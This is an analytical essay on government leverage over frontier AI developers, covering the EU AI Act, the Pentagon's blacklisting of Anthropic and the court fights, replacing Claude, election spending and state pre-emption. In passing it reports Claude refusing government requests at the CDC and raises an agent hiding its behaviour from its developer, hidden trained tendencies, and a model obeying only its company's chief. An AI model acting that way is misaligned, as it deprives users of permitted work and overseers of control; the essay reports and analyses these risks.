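The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer must notify the European Commission when it trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and must test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. As enacted, the law also let the Commission demand documents, examine models itself and impose fines from August 2026. These are stronger powers than any American agency has under the voluntary agreements. But the Act mostly concerns models that companies put on the European market, and it largely exempts research and testing before that point.

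The arrangements in force in early December 2026 compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Compulsory? | Covers models used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | No | Only if the developer offers them |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | No, it concerns models nearing release |
| UK AI Security Institute testing | No | Only if the developer offers them |
| California's Act | Yes | Yes, through the developer's own summaries |
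| EU AI Act | Yes | Mostly not |

Governments therefore learn the most when a developer voluntarily gives them access. When they can require disclosure, they mostly receive documents the developer has written, except in the EU, where the Commission can examine a model once it is on the market.

### Distance, access and expertise

Parliament could not change the distance to India, but governments can do something about a frontier developer's advantage, which comes from having access to its models and employing people who understand them. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, but OpenAI set the scope of their investigation and could remove non-public information from their report. Governments could pass a law that lets inspectors in without having to accept those terms.

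Expertise is harder to obtain by law, but a government can hire experts. Cryptography is probably the easiest case, because the NSA has recruited mathematicians for decades and, as Soghoian notes, claims to employ more of them than anyone else in the United States. Few governments have comparable expertise in training frontier models. Officials dealt quickly with the discoveries of December 2026, but they may not do as well with a warning about, say, an agent that hides its behaviour from its developer.

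The comparison with the Company is strongest where the developer itself cannot explain its model's behavior. A government cannot use inspectors or a court order to obtain an explanation that nobody at the developer has. It could instead forbid the developer to continue using a model until the developer finds out why it misbehaved, but that would require something close to the licensing power that the American order of June 2026 disclaims.

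## Whether governments can do without an AI developer

A government that learns something alarming about a developer still has to decide whether it can do without the developer's models. Losing one firm matters little if a rival sells a similar model, but losing the whole industry would leave the government with no frontier models. A country without its own developers also has to worry about the government of the country that has them. The Pentagon found it hard to drop a single firm in 2026, when it blacklisted Anthropic while using the firm's model, Claude, in a war.

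### Two uses Anthropic refused

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history, most of it undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms were looser for the military than for other customers and allowed, for example, offensive hacking. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons fire without human involvement.

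In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

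On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the Secretary of Defense). Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for foreign companies that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

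Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, relying on a memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations. The memorandum called the company an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

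### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's orders in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. The penalties came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Hegseth complained of "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael listed Anthropic's hostile tone in the press among the reasons for distrusting it in his memorandum. Lin did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, noting that it was free to choose its suppliers.

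The federal appeals court in Washington heard the other case, about a designation under a 2018 law on government purchasing. In April it refused to suspend the designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court thought financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of military supply during a war. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

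On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk that the law covered. According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the reasons were that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation overseas. Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

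The courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about the government's motive. Katsas's majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. Lin thought the refusal alone would not have led to such penalties, because the Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for about two years while praising Claude. Her finding is more convincing for Hegseth's wider boycott than for the decision to drop Claude. A buyer that wants an unrestricted model has good reason to change suppliers, but no obvious reason to stop its contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

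On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In November the case was still open and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force, while Lin's ruling blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott.

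### Seven months to replace Claude

Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model that the Pentagon had authorised for classified work. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael described a "whoa moment" when Pentagon leaders realised that they might depend on one supplier "without another alternative". Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, which the contractor Palantir runs and the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence. Air Force Times cites Reuters reports that the military used Claude in its operations against Iran and kept using it after the blacklisting.

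People inside the Pentagon disagreed about how hard it would be to replace Claude. Michael predicted little disruption and told reporters that OpenAI's models were already in use, according to MeriTalk. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) reports the opposite view. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* suggests that both could have been right, because technicians can swap one model for another on a classified network in minutes, but people who have learned to rely on Claude take much longer to retrain. Replacement systems also needed new security certificates.

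The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products, a period that ended at the start of September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 11 September officials still expected to need until October to move all classified work. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news story, cites a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using the products. It puts the delay at about two months, but measured from the 180-day deadline the delay was closer to one. The change therefore took about seven months, much less than the users had feared. It is less clear what the change cost or how well the replacements work.

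The Pentagon could therefore do without Claude, at least for ordinary work. It had also caused much of its own dependence by approving only one model for secret networks. To get around that dependence, it only had to approve competitors that already existed, whereas Guatemala had to build a highway to get around United Fruit's railway.

Anthropic's Mythos model was harder to give up. The company announced in April that it would offer Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, and on 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. News reports cited by the district court indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to use the model. The agency is part of the Pentagon, so one branch of the department was apparently adopting Anthropic's newest model while the rest was removing the company's older ones.

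### Who coerced whom?

Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Anthropic did withhold something the Pentagon wanted, but it was only asking the Pentagon to keep to terms it had already accepted. It did not threaten to cut off existing work, and it offered to help with its own replacement. The Pentagon did not give in, and bought from other companies instead.

The government's behaviour looks more like coercion. It set a deadline, threatened to compel Anthropic by law, and tried to cut the company off from every military contractor. Anthropic kept both restrictions, but the pressure was expensive. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and that the company says it has lost billions of dollars in business. The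 Stuart kings had similar power over the East India Company, because they could license its competitors.

### A supplier's veto

The best argument for the government is that elected leaders should decide how a country fights, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case. Its lawyer Joel Thayer argues that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

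A veto would be most dangerous during an operation. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the restrictions. Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down unexpectedly and causing an operation to fail.

The evidence that Anthropic could have caused such a failure is weak. Its two restrictions were contract terms. Once the Pentagon had a model on its own systems, Anthropic could not see what users asked, change the model or switch it off. Lin describes one episode in which Claude refused government requests, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

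The government's more serious worry was that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral views into a future model before delivering it. The Pentagon tests new models before using them, but it might miss a hidden tendency, since even developers cannot fully explain their models' behaviour. Judge Neomi Rao, who voted with Katsas, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. The risk of hidden tendencies is therefore a good reason to use several suppliers and test all their models, rather than to exclude only one supplier.

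### Punishing a supplier that refuses

Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic's petition warns the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. The government needs to know if a developer finds its model unsafe for some military purpose, but a developer that has seen what happened to Anthropic may prefer not to tell it.

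The restriction on surveillance was meant to protect Americans from their own government. A government that wanted to run a secret surveillance programme would need a supplier, whose refusal might be the only objection it met. But Anthropic's refusal could do little to prevent such a programme while its rivals were willing to sell. A law against these uses would bind every supplier and would come from elected politicians instead of a company.

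Changing suppliers was enough to address the fear that Anthropic could veto the Pentagon's work. By October, no Anthropic executive had any say over that work. Hegseth's wider boycott would not have given the military more control over its own systems, and would mostly have hurt Anthropic.

### How close the rivals are

The Pentagon could replace Claude because other companies had models of similar quality. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single index. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is roughly four months of progress. On 17 November Epoch reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

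The two models may differ more than the index suggests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results against the standard it expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Military work is very different from Epoch's, so this result does not directly show what the Pentagon lost. It does suggest that an agency should try a replacement on its own tasks before relying on published scores.

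### How a short lead could grow

This closeness may not last. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, accepts that the leading companies are a few months apart and that their products are fairly interchangeable. But she argues that if AI began to speed up AI research enormously, even a lead that stayed at a few months would mean a much larger gap in capability, because each month would bring far more progress.

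Epoch's numbers make the arithmetic easy to follow. The gap between two companies is roughly the speed of progress multiplied by the length of the lead:

gap = points per year × lead in years

At today's rate of 14 index points a year, a four-month lead amounts to about 5 points. If progress became ten times faster, the same lead would amount to about 47 points, or more than three years of progress at today's rate. The factor of ten is arbitrary, and the index might not mean much so far above today's scores.

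Cotra then argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If one company's model were far better than all the others, only that model could defend against its own misuse, and a country might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". The police and the army would then depend on one company, and they could not trust their own tools if it had trained the model to obey its chief executive. The company might also refuse to sell its best model to anyone, and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

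The argument depends on rivals staying the same number of months behind. They could catch up sooner by hiring the leader's staff or stealing its methods. They could also fall further behind, since the leader would be the first to benefit from faster research. Cotra says much depends on how quickly AI improves once it can do the research itself, which nobody has observed yet.

The government might also step in before a company became so powerful. One reader, Linch, replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely. The Anthropic dispute gives this some support, because Trump acted within a day of Amodei's refusal. But the government could move that fast partly because it could turn to other AI developers. The interest in Mythos suggests that officials become more accommodating when a blacklisted company has something they particularly want.

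Cotra suggests two rules, one on access to companies' internal models and one on whose orders models obey. She also considers keeping several companies level with one another, but points out that a tighter race would leave them less time to make their models safe.

### Is the industry too big to fail?

The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from three other American developers, OpenAI, Google and xAI. If all three had refused the same two uses as Anthropic, Hegseth could have turned only to foreign or open models. A refusal by all three may not be very likely, given how quickly OpenAI took the work. However, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, so opposition to the Pentagon's terms extended beyond Anthropic.

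A government can also depend on an industry for jobs, growth and financial stability. A firm is "too big to fail" if its collapse would do so much damage that the state feels obliged to rescue it, as Parliament rescued the East India Company after the crash of 1772. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised US output by about 0.3 percent. The effect is fairly small for such a large boom because most of the money goes on imports. Including the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6 percent.

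On these figures, the industry is not too big to fail. The American economy usually grows by about 2 percent a year, so it would make up a 0.6 percent loss in about four months. But Furman measured what the boom has added so far, and a crash could destroy much more. Investors and lenders would lose money on half-finished data centres, and one failure could spread through the stakes that AI firms own in one another.

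A rescue might not need to save any particular developer. If OpenAI or Anthropic went bankrupt, a rival could buy its models and chips and hire its staff. The government would have a stronger reason to protect lenders, or the supply of computing power, than to keep the company's management in place. It could also set conditions for its help, as Parliament did in 1773.

Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". If those gains become large, companies and public offices will find it harder to stop using AI, whoever supplies it. Cotra's argument about defence also applies to the whole industry today. A government can choose who helps it find weaknesses in its software, but it can't safely do without such help if attackers also have capable models.

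### What other countries could lose

A country with no frontier developer depends on foreign companies and the governments that control them. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, divide a country's control over AI into data, computing power, models and norms (its own languages and values). They find that India has made progress on data, computing power and norms but has less control over models. The government's main AI programme has a budget of about $1.14 billion, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI and its partners plan to spend on Stargate. Even with more money, India would need chips designed by American firms and made in Taiwan and South Korea.

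Singh and Sengupta model how open to foreign AI such a country should be. Openness, O, runs from 0 (complete isolation) to 1. The benefit of openness is g ln(1 + kO), which grows more slowly as a country opens up, and the cost of dependence is pO, which grows steadily. If α is how much the country values sovereignty over openness, and λ is how much it worries about risk, the best level of openness (when it lies between 0 and 1) is:

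O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

A country should therefore be less open if it cares more about sovereignty or thinks dependence is riskier, but it should rarely cut itself off completely. This is sensible, but the model assumes that the harm from dependence rises smoothly, whereas a real country could lose its supply overnight because of a decision in Washington. The formula therefore gives little help with preparing for a sudden loss.

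Oil-producing countries had one advantage over countries that host AI companies. Yew and colleagues point out that foreign oil companies came to get something the host country had, while AI companies present themselves as bringing something the host lacks. When Mexico took over American oil companies in 1938, the oil was still in Mexican ground. A country that seized a foreign company's data centre would get ageing chips and models that would never improve. Host countries do have data, electricity and customers to bargain with, and Yew and colleagues warn that the language of "sovereign AI" can hide how much a company takes from a country in return.

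What a country could lose depends on how it gets its AI:

| What the country uses | Who could withhold it | What the country could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| A model over the internet | The developer or its home government | A rival's model or an open one |
| A model on its own computers | The developer could stop supplying new versions | The old version |
| An open-weight model it has downloaded | Nobody, though the next version might not be open | The old version |
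| Imported AI chips | The chipmaker or the US government | Older or less powerful chips |

Anthropic could not switch off models that were already on the Pentagon's systems, so a country that runs a model on its own computers has some protection from a sudden cut-off. This protection is temporary, because the model will fall behind newer ones and the country will eventually need new chips.

The United States already uses its control over chips in this way. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. Advanced AI chips now need an American licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule targets China, whose developers had been using Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. But it also gives Washington influence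 over which customers data centres in those countries can serve.

Even a country with strong developers can be vulnerable. Citing unnamed sources, the Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. A country that only wants to run existing models needs far fewer chips than Moonshot does, so a cutoff might barely affect it at first. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and if Chinese developers slow down, countries that want to avoid depending on American companies will have a weaker alternative.

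## AI developers' influence over the officials who regulate them

A government that can replace a developer may still be reluctant to regulate it if the officials responsible have come to serve the industry. The East India Company paid courtiers in the 1690s and later had shareholders in Parliament, and United Fruit had influential friends in Washington. AI companies' founders and investors now spend heavily on American elections, and some senior officials have owned shares in AI companies or worked for their investors. Officials also rely on the industry's advice when they write rules, because the companies know the technology best.

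### Lobbying or capture?

An official who finds a company's argument convincing has not been captured. In a 2014 book on regulatory capture, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for alleging it. The accuser should explain what policy would have served the public, then show that the actual policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted and that the industry deliberately caused this shift.

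People disagree about which AI policies would serve the public. Much of the industry wants one national law instead of fifty state laws. A politician may vote for that because of the industry's money, or because they think it is good policy. It is more suspicious if politicians change their position after receiving the money, favour a company whose shares they own over its rivals, or side with the industry against their own voters.

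### Election money

Most of the industry's election money goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors.

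Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarises the industry's argument that fifty sets of rules would slow development and help China.

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of it goes towards elections. The condition may limit election spending less than it appears to, because donors who would have funded the nonprofit's policy work can give to campaigns instead.

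Sledge calculated from federal campaign records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, together slightly more than Sledge's $21.3 million.

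Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but it is hard to say how much its spending contributed. Public First had outspent it nearly two to one, and Lasher also campaigned on AI safety.

The networks spent much less on the general election in November. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) put the total at $8.5 million by late October. Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The article's sources thought the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

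Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. That is more than 5 percent of what the networks had spent by late October, so some of it probably came too late for Sledge's count. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost.

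These results don't show that the money was useless, because 2026 was a bad year for Republicans generally. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, helped by anger over data centres. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

A widely reported count of election losses is weaker evidence about AI spending than it appears, because most of the money spent on the losing side came from the cryptocurrency industry. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. These super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone, while AI super PACs spent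 $79 million across 68 seats in the whole election cycle.

### Why a lost race can still frighten legislators

Leading the Future borrowed its strategy from Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC. Fairshake raised a very large fund and used it to punish politicians who wanted stricter regulation and reward those who might be friendly. Politicians who are never targeted can still see what happens to the few who are.

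A legislator considering proposing an AI law has to weigh it against the risk of an expensive campaign. Most legislators care more about other issues, so even a small risk may deter them. A super PAC can have this effect without winning every race, because even a candidate who survives its attacks has to raise a lot of money to respond.

The threat becomes less frightening if the super PAC, Fairshake, keeps losing. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake claimed credit. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning, and he won anyway. Fairshake said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White thinks that much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from fear, and that legislators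 now have less to be afraid of.

The Bores race probably had a mixed effect on other legislators. They saw one part of the industry spend $8 million against someone who had written an AI safety law, and another part spend nearly twice as much to help him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

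Opposing AI networks both spend money on politics, so it is hard to argue that the industry simply bought Congress. The East India Company also had rivals who paid to lobby against it. But both AI networks rely on donors with a stake in the technology, so politicians who think nobody should build frontier models are unlikely to get much help from either.

Spending on safe seats may also be a better investment than it looks. Sledge suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the aim may be to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to stop a bill. Voters may also find it hard to learn who paid for what. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

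### Officials with shares or careers in the industry

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. The White House gave him waivers from the conflict-of-interest rules, on the basis that he had sold or was selling most of the relevant assets. That November, The New York Times counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules and that the job had cost him money. Like the MPs who owned East India Company stock, he could openly make policy for an industry in which he had a stake.

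Sacks used his position as the White House's AI chief to support a ban on state AI laws, which the industry wanted. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) describes how a group of technology companies, with his backing, tried to get the ban into the annual defence bill. By 2 December they appeared to have failed, but nine days later Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

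Sacks's investments gave him a motive, but by themselves they are weak evidence of capture. He presumably invested in AI because he thought well of it, and someone with that opinion would probably dislike state regulation even without owning shares. A national law would also help the whole industry, so it's hard to identify any favour to his own companies. Evidence that he had helped a company he part-owned against a competitor would be much stronger.

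Careers raise the same difficulty. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, came from Andreessen Horowitz, the firm whose founders gave Leading the Future $50 million between them. In Britain, Rishi Sunak set up what is now the AI Security Institute when he was prime minister, and in October 2025 he became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. He said he would give the money to charity, and the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government on the companies' behalf. There is no sign that he favoured Anthropic in office. The bigger risk is that serving officials will see what sort of jobs their predecessors get and favour companies that might hire them.

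Elon Musk is the clearest case of an AI company's owner with political connections. He spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump, and worked for the White House in early 2025. His company xAI later sued to overturn a Minnesota law against "nudification" software, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nude ones. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company.

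The department already had orders to challenge state AI laws, so it might have joined the case regardless of who owned xAI. Musk had also quarrelled bitterly with Trump in June 2025. Still, it was an odd law to challenge if the government mainly wanted to keep America ahead in AI.

### The industry's advice

In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies influence American rules. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what officials think the problem is. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control of information. The experts mostly worried that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation or none. The interviews collected opinions rather than measuring influence, and they took place before the industry's super PACs existed. But they suggest that election money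 is only a small part of the companies' influence.

In 2022, for example, OpenAI advised European officials that general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk under the planned AI Act. Time reported in 2023 that earlier drafts had leaned towards treating them that way and that the version the European Parliament approved did not. This case is hard to judge, because OpenAI had an obvious interest in the change but also a reasonable argument that the danger of a general-purpose system depends heavily on what people use it for. The final Act did impose duties on the makers of such systems.

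Some American legislators want AI law to draw on the industry's knowledge. In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, large developers would write their own plans for managing catastrophic risks, drawing partly on methods the industry already accepts. The plans would have to meet minimum requirements set by a new official in the Commerce Department.

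The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years, would also have to hire an outside organisation to assess whether their precautions were good enough. The government would license these organisations, but the developers would choose among them, so an assessor would have some reason to be lenient in order to keep a client. The bill's sponsors evidently saw this problem, because the bill would require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the assessors were independent of the AI industry.

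In other respects the bill is fairly tough. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even one used only internally, and would allow fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. An industry that had captured the bill's drafters would be very unlikely to have asked for these provisions, but it might have accepted them in exchange for getting rid of the state laws.

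### The fight over state laws

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one, which lawyers call pre-emption. The industry and its allies have tried to get this since 2025:

| Date | What they tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A clause in the budget bill to block state AI laws | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | A similar clause in the defence bill | Supporters could not get it in |
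| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | The Justice Department began to challenge state laws |
| March 2026 | A White House plan for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Congress did not pass it |
| June 2026 | A draft bill to block state laws on AI development for three years | Its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act the next month |
| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules | It was still a proposal in late November |
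| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, with narrower pre-emption | It did not become law, and Trahan wants to change it |

None of this had produced a federal statute by 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to cancel state laws by himself. In practice, the executive order seems consistent with this view, since it relies on lawsuits and on withholding some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

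Such pressure can work without a change in federal law. xAI and the Justice Department sued Colorado over its AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the Act with a weaker one, which EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The lawsuits may well have sped up the change. But Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original Act when he signed it in 2024, so Colorado might have weakened it anyway.

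The FRONTIER Act's sponsors aimed its pre-emption clause at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The clause would have stopped states from adding their own rules on how developers disclose catastrophic risks, report incidents or undergo audits, without affecting other state laws, such as those protecting children. Bores's RAISE Act was among its targets, so the industry could have gained more from this clause than from beating him in New York.

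Opposition came from both left and right. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the Republican Chip Roy called pre-emption a "non-starter". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours regulation, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Its president, Brad Carson, who also co-founded Public First, complained that the June draft turned a floor into a "federal ceiling", according to ArcaMax.

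On 19 November, sixteen days after the election, Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal law and override only weaker ones. Companies that want a single set of rules would lose much of the benefit of preemption. The timing suggests that the Democrats' victory gave her more bargaining power, though she may also have been responding to earlier criticism. Her proposal leaves open who would decide whether a state's law is more protective, and a developer with good lawyers could probably dispute that for years.

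### Unpopular, and not always successful

Public opinion is against the AI industry, which wants light regulation. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities in both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. Politicians therefore have a good reason to resist the industry, and siding with it is riskier for them than defending the East India Company was for an MP.

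State legislators have resisted AI developers' influence fairly often. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025. Some of these were probably uncontroversial, and the industry won important concessions on others. California's governor vetoed a safety bill in 2024 after OpenAI and several investors opposed it, and signed a milder one a year later with Anthropic's support. New York's governor softened the RAISE Act before signing it. These compromises look more like ordinary lobbying than regulatory capture, since the states still imposed duties that much of the industry had not wanted.

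Congress had done very little by comparison. As of September, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Congress is slow about most things, so the delay may not reflect the industry's power. Inaction also leaves the state laws in force, which is not what Leading the Future wants. A few allies in safe seats can help block a strict federal law, but the industry needs a majority to override the states.

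The Trump administration has not simply followed the industry. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, when officials who had spent months dismissing the security risks of AI began to take them seriously. They seem to have changed their minds because of what the model could do, as officials who had not been captured by the industry would.

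Later in the year AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could agree to slow down development together. Antitrust law generally forbids such agreements between competitors. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators were willing to help. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to shut out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

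The refusal is evidence against the idea that the leading developers control the administration. It is weaker evidence against control by the industry's investors, who may not have wanted to slow down. Officials serving people like Andreessen and Horowitz might well have given the same answer.

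## Which historical checks have a working counterpart for AI

Officials who want to restrain an AI developer still need some means of doing it. Most of the checks that limited the East India Company, United Fruit and ITT have a rough counterpart for AI. Several of these are voluntary, though, and some are still untried. In early December 2026 they stood as follows:

| What limited the older firms | Closest counterpart for AI | In force? | Tested? |
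|---|---|---|---|
| Charters that expired | Government contracts | Yes, but developers need no licence | Yes, against Anthropic |
| Supervisors over the Company's government | The White House Accord | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December | No |
| The end of monopoly | Rival developers and antitrust law | Yes | Partly, when the Pentagon replaced Claude |
| Leaks and hearings | Press reports, testimony and whistleblower law | Yes | Partly |
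| Lawsuits | State cases against OpenAI | Yes | Too early to tell |
| Takeover by the state | Public stakes or nationalisation | No | No |

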